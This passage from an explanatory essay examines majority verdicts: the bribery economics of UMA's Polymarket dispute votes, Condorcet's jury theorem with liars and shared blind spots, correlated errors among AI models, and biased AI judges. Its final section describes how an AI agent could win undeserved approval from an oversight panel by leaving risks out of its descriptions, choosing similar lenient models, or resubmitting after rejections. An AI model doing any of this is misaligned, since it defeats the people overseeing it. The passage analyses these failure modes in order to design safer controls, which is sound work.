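Large holders have more reason to protect the token's value. But as Liu and colleagues note, the loss they risk has no fixed relation to what they could gain from a particular market, and it doesn't compensate the people who lost their bets. If the 25% claim is right, voters cast about 20 million tokens on the Ukraine question. A majority of them, at roughly $1.50 each, would have been worth about $15 million. Buying that many would have raised the price, but the buyer could have used them again in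 later votes with far more money at stake.

### What has changed since

In August 2025, UMA's voters approved limiting who may propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets to a whitelist. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the initial list had 37 addresses, which belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users with a good record. Anyone may still dispute a proposal.

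The change addresses a real problem, because Liu and colleagues found that proposers who answered too early had caused more than half of the disputes they studied. It might have stopped the first step of the Ukraine case. But it left the final vote as it was, and the number of disputes has kept growing. According to The Defiant, more than 1,150 markets had been disputed in 2026 by the middle of the year, already more than in all of 2025. The increase doesn't mean that the list failed, because Polymarket's overall growth may account for much of it.

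OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) examined software that connects UMA to a new version of Polymarket. Disputes can still lead to a token vote, which the audit treated as a trusted outside system and did not review. The audit also mentions that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market. According to PolymarketGuide's *What is an Oracle?*, Polymarket already uses its own staff instead of UMA for its American site. Traders there have to trust the company, but they know who is responsible.

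A lawsuit also alleges that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation, as Vigna (2026) reported in July in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*.

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models could do the voters' job by asking five models to decide 259 disputed markets, searching the web for evidence from before each vote. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's verdict in 232 of them, or 89.6%. The models can therefore usually predict what the token holders decide, but the study doesn't show how often the models or the token holders are right, because it used UMA's verdicts as the correct answers. A model that correctly answered "no" to a question like the Ukraine one would be marked wrong.

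Liu and colleagues would keep the vote but let anyone who disputes the result post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. Voters who supported a wrong answer would lose their stake, which would go to the people they harmed. The system would accept a disputed market only if the stake needed to control the vote was at least as large as the possible gain from a false verdict. In a simulation with past Polymarket data and the paper's baseline assumptions about the cost of checking evidence, rewards of at most $120 attracted enough voters for 99% of the accepted markets.

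The threat of losing a large stake would deter bribery far better than a possible fall in the token's price. But the threat works only if the reviewer is honest and competent, and a question such as what counts as a suit may not have a clear enough answer to justify taking someone's stake.

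## Majority verdicts of human and AI advisors

UMA's voters rule on questions of fact that no program can check. Someone who asks several doctors or AI models the same question and follows the majority uses much the same method, though usually without betting. The mathematical argument for trusting such a majority dates to 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French philosopher Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. His theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and that the voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. Political philosophers use results of this kind to argue that democracies tend to decide well (Dietrich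 and Spiekermann, *Jury Theorems*, 2021).

If n voters are each right with probability q, and n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n,k) × q^k × (1−q)^(n−k), summed over every k greater than n/2.

*When the crowd gets it wrong* gives this formula and its premises. Suppose nine advisors answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. Their majority verdict is right 90.1% of the time. With 21 such advisors, the figure rises to 97.4%.

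### Dishonest advisors

Advisors on such a panel are supposed to vote for the answer they believe, and an honest advisor is one who does. Suppose three of the nine are dishonest and always vote for the wrong answer. Two thirds of the panel is honest, but a correct verdict now needs at least five of the six honest advisors to be right. The probability of that is 6 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3 + 0.7⁶, or 42%. The majority verdict is therefore less likely to be right than a coin toss, and much less likely to be right than any one honest advisor.

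A protocol that tolerates any minority of corrupt parties relies on honest parties to send the correct message every time. Honest advisors make mistakes, and the dishonest ones can add their votes to those mistakes. In a large panel, if a share f is dishonest and always votes wrongly, and the honest members are right with probability p, the correct answer gets a share (1 − f)p of the votes. This exceeds one half only if

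f < 1 − 1/(2p).

If honest members are always right, the limit on the share of liars is one half. It falls to 44% if honest members are right 90% of the time, 29% if they are right 70% of the time, and 17% if they are right 60% of the time. In the 70% case, a panel with three liars out of nine is over the limit, so enlarging it in the same proportions makes the majority less likely to be right. With 33 liars among 99 members, the majority is right only about 19% of the time.

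This is the worst case, because the liars must always know the right answer to vote wrongly every time. If the three liars are as fallible as everyone else and each votes against their own judgment, the panel of nine is still right 67% of the time.

### A shared blind spot

Now suppose all nine advisors are honest, but they all get one kind of question wrong, and it makes up 20% of the questions. Each advisor is still right 70% of the time overall, so it is right on 87.5% of the other questions. If the advisors' errors on those are independent, the majority is almost always right on them. The panel is then right 79.8% of the time overall, and adding more advisors who get the same 20% wrong cannot raise this above 80%.

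| Panel size | Independent errors | Shared blind spot on 20% of questions | One third always votes wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 49.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% | 42.0% |
| 21 | 97.4% | 80.0% | 35.5% |
| 99 | Over 99.9% | 80.0% | About 19% |

Advisors can share a blind spot even if none of them is defective. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that jurors don't observe whether the defendant is guilty. They all observe the same body of evidence, and so do the members of many expert panels. If a witness has convincingly misidentified the defendant, careful jurors will probably all be misled, whether there are twelve of them or twelve hundred.

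In an earlier working paper, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argued that the theorem's two premises are in tension, and they questioned the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. In the example, one of the premises is false whether the questions are considered together or by kind. Averaged over all questions, each advisor is right 70% of the time, but their errors aren't independent, because they all fail on the same 20%. Within each kind of question, the errors are independent, but the advisors are never right on the 20%.

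A common precaution is to act only on a clear majority, for example by requiring seven of the panel's nine members to agree before it gives a verdict. This trades liveness for safety, as raising the number of required votes does in a payment network.

| Panel of nine | Wrong verdict, 5 votes needed | Wrong verdict, 7 votes needed | No verdict, 7 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 9.9% | 0.4% | 53.3% |
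| Three always vote wrongly | 58.0% | 7.0% | 93.0% |
| Shared blind spot | 20.2% | 20.0% | 7.4% |

The stricter rule helps a lot against independent errors and limits the damage from liars, but it barely helps against a shared blind spot, because the advisors all make the same mistake. A unanimous verdict of nine advisors is right more than 99.9% of the time when errors are independent, but only 55% of the time with the blind spot, where an eight-to-one verdict is almost always right. Real blind spots are less absolute, but someone who doesn't know whether the advisors share one can't tell how far to trust a unanimous verdict.

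### When people hear each other's answers

People's errors can become correlated because they hear what others think. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) reports an experiment in which 144 people made estimates. Even mild social influence made the estimates less diverse without making the group more accurate. The truth more often lay near the edge of the narrower range of answers, yet people grew more confident. An outsider who saw only the final answers would have taken the agreement as a sign of accuracy.

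Later work shows that influence can also help. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments in which 2,885 people first made estimates alone, then exchanged information and revised them. Whether a group improved depended on how its first estimates were distributed. Groups in which some members had more influence than others tended to do better when a few guesses were far too high and dominated the average, while equal influence worked better when there were no such outliers.

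This is a good reason not to forbid discussion in every panel, but a weaker one for panels that vote yes or no. The improvement was in averages that a few extreme guesses had distorted. An extreme error can't distort a majority vote in the same way, because each advisor has only one vote.

The order in which advisors answer can also affect the accuracy of a majority verdict. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* models a group whose members decide at different times. If their information is even modestly correlated, a majority of the earliest deciders can be less accurate than one member picked at random. A panel that closes the vote as soon as five answers agree may therefore lose accuracy.

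### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI models from different companies can make the same mistakes without communicating. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

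| | Same wrong answer, by chance | Same wrong answer, observed |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even across different companies and designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. As with mining pools that use different tags, the names may be a poor guide to where the answers come from.

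These figures don't directly show how accurate a panel of models would be, because they don't measure how often two models are wrong at the same time. They do show that split votes among mistaken members protect a panel less than it seems. On a question with four possible answers, the right answer can win without a majority if those members divide their votes among the three wrong ones. This happens less often if they mostly choose the same wrong answer. Some of the agreement among the best models might also come from errors in the answer key, since good models would then agree on a correct answer that is marked wrong.

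Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model instead, around 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% isn't an error rate. But someone rejected by one firm would learn little from a second firm's rejection if the two firms' models rate applicants similarly.

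Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, they would give the same answer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 81.3%. The measure is

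(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models actually agree 91% of the time, the score is (0.91 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.52. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly favor different answers don't count as disagreeing completely.

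The group used it to study AI judges, models that grade the work of other models. Nine judges marked other models' free-form answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because more accurate models are also more similar to a good judge. But after the group controlled for accuracy, the correlations for the nine judges were still between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

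Kim and colleagues found the same kind of bias and explained how it can arise. A judge that makes a certain mistake will accept the same mistake in another answer, and will mark down a better model for being right where the judge is wrong. A panel of judges with similar errors would therefore overrate weak work that shares those errors and underrate work better than their own.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Both studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. If the trend has continued, a panel of today's best models would be more accurate than a panel of older ones but would gain less from voting.

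### Advisors who are usually wrong

Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If nine independent advisors are each right 41% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time, because voting amplifies whichever answer the members tend to favor. On some questions, even good AI models seem to be right less than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for research on AI safety. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote each proposal in response to a short description of a problem. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and rated one at least two points above the other. A model is right if it prefers the proposal that the researcher rated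 higher. By the same standard, other researchers' scores were right an estimated 77% of the time.

The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so every model except Fable 5 scored close enough to 50% that it could have been guessing.

The evidence of a real bias is better for the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 60% of all pairs and on 69% of the 74 whose proposals answered different prompts, so it must have been right on only about four of these 18. The models often focused on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although the instructions told them not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, the models' accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

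If nine models each had a 23% chance of being right on such a pair, a majority vote would be no more accurate than a single model. The majority would be right less than 4% of the time if the models' errors were independent, and 23% of the time if they always agreed. Eighteen pairs is a small sample, but the effect of removing the prompt makes luck a less likely explanation.

Voting wouldn't close the gap between Fable 5 and the human researchers either. Nine independent advisors who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority 73% of the time, still below a single researcher's 77%. Nine copies of Fable 5 would gain less, because they would share its biases.

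A second study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), compared AI judgments with scientists' own ratings of ideas. A judge built on OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research agreed with the scientists on which of two ideas was more feasible in 41% of cases, on which was more novel in 43%, and on probability in 55%. After training on scientists' preferences, a smaller model reached 62% on feasibility and 69% on novelty in biology. In this case, training one judge brought agreement above one half on both criteria, which adding more untrained judges to a majority vote could not have done.

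In principle, someone could also use an advisor that is reliably right 41% of the time by doing the opposite of what it recommends, which would be right 59% of the time. But they would first need to test the advisor on enough questions of the same kind, with known answers, to establish that it is right less than half the time.

Both studies measure correctness by agreement with experts, who can be wrong. The safety researchers' first judgments agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time for a considered opinion, since the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models wrote little and couldn't search the web. This is a fair objection to treating the scores as the best that either can do, but it matters less for people who would use a panel in the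 same hurried way.

The researchers' discussions also show that a panel can gain by giving up some independence. In 17% of disagreements, one of the two researchers had misread the proposal, which a conversation can correct. Discussion alone didn't help, since agreement with researchers outside the conversation went from 53% to 49%. But among judgments held with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%. The comparison with outsiders is important because two people can also persuade each other of the same mistake.

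### What to ask about a panel

The failures of ledgers and custody committees suggest questions for anyone who relies on a panel's verdict.

| Recorded failure | Question about a panel |
|---|---|
| One cloud account ran all of Multichain's nodes | Can one person or company change how most members vote? |
| Small mining pools probably passed on AntPool's templates | Do some members repeat another member's answer? |
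| Bybit's signers all saw the same false web page | Do the members get their facts from one source? |
| Three Ethereum clients had the wrong address on Holesky | Do the members share training, data or methods that could cause the same mistake? |
| Attackers rented hashrate for a few hours | What does it cost to sway enough votes, and what would a wrong verdict be worth? |
| Exchanges voted with their customers' coins on Steem | Can someone cast votes that others have left in their care? |
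| One participant can join an open network under many names | Who can add members, and could they be copies? |

The first question is especially important for AI panels. Nine advisors with different names and job descriptions may be one model with nine sets of instructions. Whoever writes the instructions or runs the servers can then change all nine votes. Using models from nine companies helps only if no intermediary can alter the question sent to them or the answers they return.

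One can test whether the members share mistakes by giving them questions with known answers, as Knight and Leveson did with their students' programs. Two advisors who are each right 70% of the time would both be wrong on about 90 of 1,000 questions if their errors were independent, and on about 210 if they had the blind spot from the example. This test takes little effort and is more informative than a list of the companies behind the models. However, it detects only mistakes that the test questions bring out, and a dishonest member can answer those questions truthfully.

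Because honest advisors sometimes err, an attacker can get a wrong verdict from a panel of nine by bribing fewer than five of them. The first dishonest vote lowers the panel's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the second to 65%, the third to 42% and the fourth to 17%. If the advisors are human, each person bribed could reveal the plot. An attacker doesn't have to bribe AI models. If a misleading document sways one copy of a model, it will probably sway the other copies too, much as one software flaw exposed the machines of Chainflip's validators.

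Copies of one advisor can make a panel less accurate even if every advisor is honest. If someone adds two copies of one advisor to the original nine, and they always vote as that advisor does, the verdict is right 86% of the time instead of 90%. With eight copies, the advisor controls nine of 17 votes and decides every question, so the panel is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single advisor. The majority may still look convincing, with up to 17 votes on one side.

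Proof of work and proof of stake weight votes by a scarce resource, so creating extra identities adds no voting power. Advice has no obvious equivalent. Weighting advisors by the computing power they use or the money they deposit would favor rich advisors rather than accurate ones. Weighting them by their record on past questions would be better, but copies of an accurate advisor all have the same good record. A panel therefore needs someone to decide who may join, which brings back the central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

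### Where advice differs from a ledger

When two payments conflict, participants in a blockchain mainly need to agree on which came first. Either order works if everyone accepts the same one, so the majority's choice settles the matter. An advisory panel, however, can agree unanimously and still be wrong about the facts.

Ledgers also have rules, such as the need for valid signatures, that anyone can check and no majority can override. Some advice can be checked in the same way. A computer can verify a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, and a buyer can try a recommended password on the locked file. For such questions, checking the answers is much better than counting votes, because one correct answer is enough. If the nine independent advisors are each right 70% of the time, at least one is right more than 99.99% of the time. If three of them are liars, the figure is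 still 99.9%.

People can't check the answers to most questions they want advisors for. Nobody can check today whether a research program will succeed in five years, or whether a patient would have recovered under a different treatment. Some answers can be partly checked. A reader can look up the sources an advisor cites, for instance, even if the conclusion remains a matter of judgment.

Punishment is also harder to apply. Ethereum slashes validators for signing contradictory messages, but an advisor who gives one wrong answer hasn't contradicted anything. Asking the same question in different ways can expose contradictions, and this is easy with AI models because a fresh copy doesn't remember the earlier question. In tests by Baig and colleagues, reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Such inconsistency shows that an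 advisor is unreliable but not necessarily dishonest, and the method doesn't catch an advisor who lies consistently.

Penalizing advisors for disagreeing with the majority would be worse than not penalizing them. Advisors would try to predict each other's answers, as SchellingCoin's voters were supposed to do, and someone with unusual but correct information would have a reason to keep quiet. Penalties make more sense when the facts eventually become known, as they do for weather forecasts and many medical diagnoses.

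Parties to a protocol can often see when another party breaks the rules, but honest members of a panel disagree all the time, so a dissenting vote is poor evidence of corruption. An advisor may also follow every rule and still approve something disastrous, like the compliant agents that He and Yu describe. A proof that a voting system tolerates a third of its members being corrupt does not show how often the rest are right.

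### When an AI system defers to a panel

Some AI systems may ask a panel before they act. An AI agent that maintains a hospital's computers, for example, could submit each major change to nine advisors, human or AI, and carry it out only if most approve. If the agent alone would approve a harmful change 20% of the time and an independent panel would do so only 10% of the time, the panel makes the hospital safer.

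However, the agent may control much of what the panel sees. It describes the change, selects the documents and decides which changes are important enough to submit. If its description leaves out a risk, whether by honest oversight or deception, all nine advisors are in the position of Bybit's signers. At least some advisors therefore need their own access to the systems and records involved.

An agent that can choose its panel has more ways to get undeserved approval. If it picks models similar to itself, the findings on AI judges suggest that they will be too generous to its work. It might also ask again after a rejection. If each panel wrongly approves a harmful change 10% of the time, and panels err independently, an agent that consults seven panels has a better than even chance of at least one approval. The rejections have to count too, so someone other than the agent should keep the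 record of what it has asked.

It is harder to decide what the agent should do when it believes the panel itself has failed. An agent that always obeys the panel can be controlled by anyone who captures five votes. If many agents consult the same panel, capturing those votes gives control of all of them. But an agent that may overrule the panel whenever it suspects corruption isn't bound by the panel at all. A mistaken or deceptive agent could also claim that the panel was corrupt, and outsiders might be unable to distinguish its claim from a correct one.

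Giving the agent and the panel separate vetoes can reduce both risks. The agent may refuse to make a change that the panel has approved, and must report why, but it may not make a change that the panel has rejected. In the hospital example, a harmful change would then need approval from both, which happens 2% of the time if their errors are independent. If both miss the same 10% of harmful changes, at least 10% still get through. However, either can also block a useful change, and when an agent has to stop a cyberattack or keep a ventilator running, doing nothing can be as harmful as doing the wrong thing.
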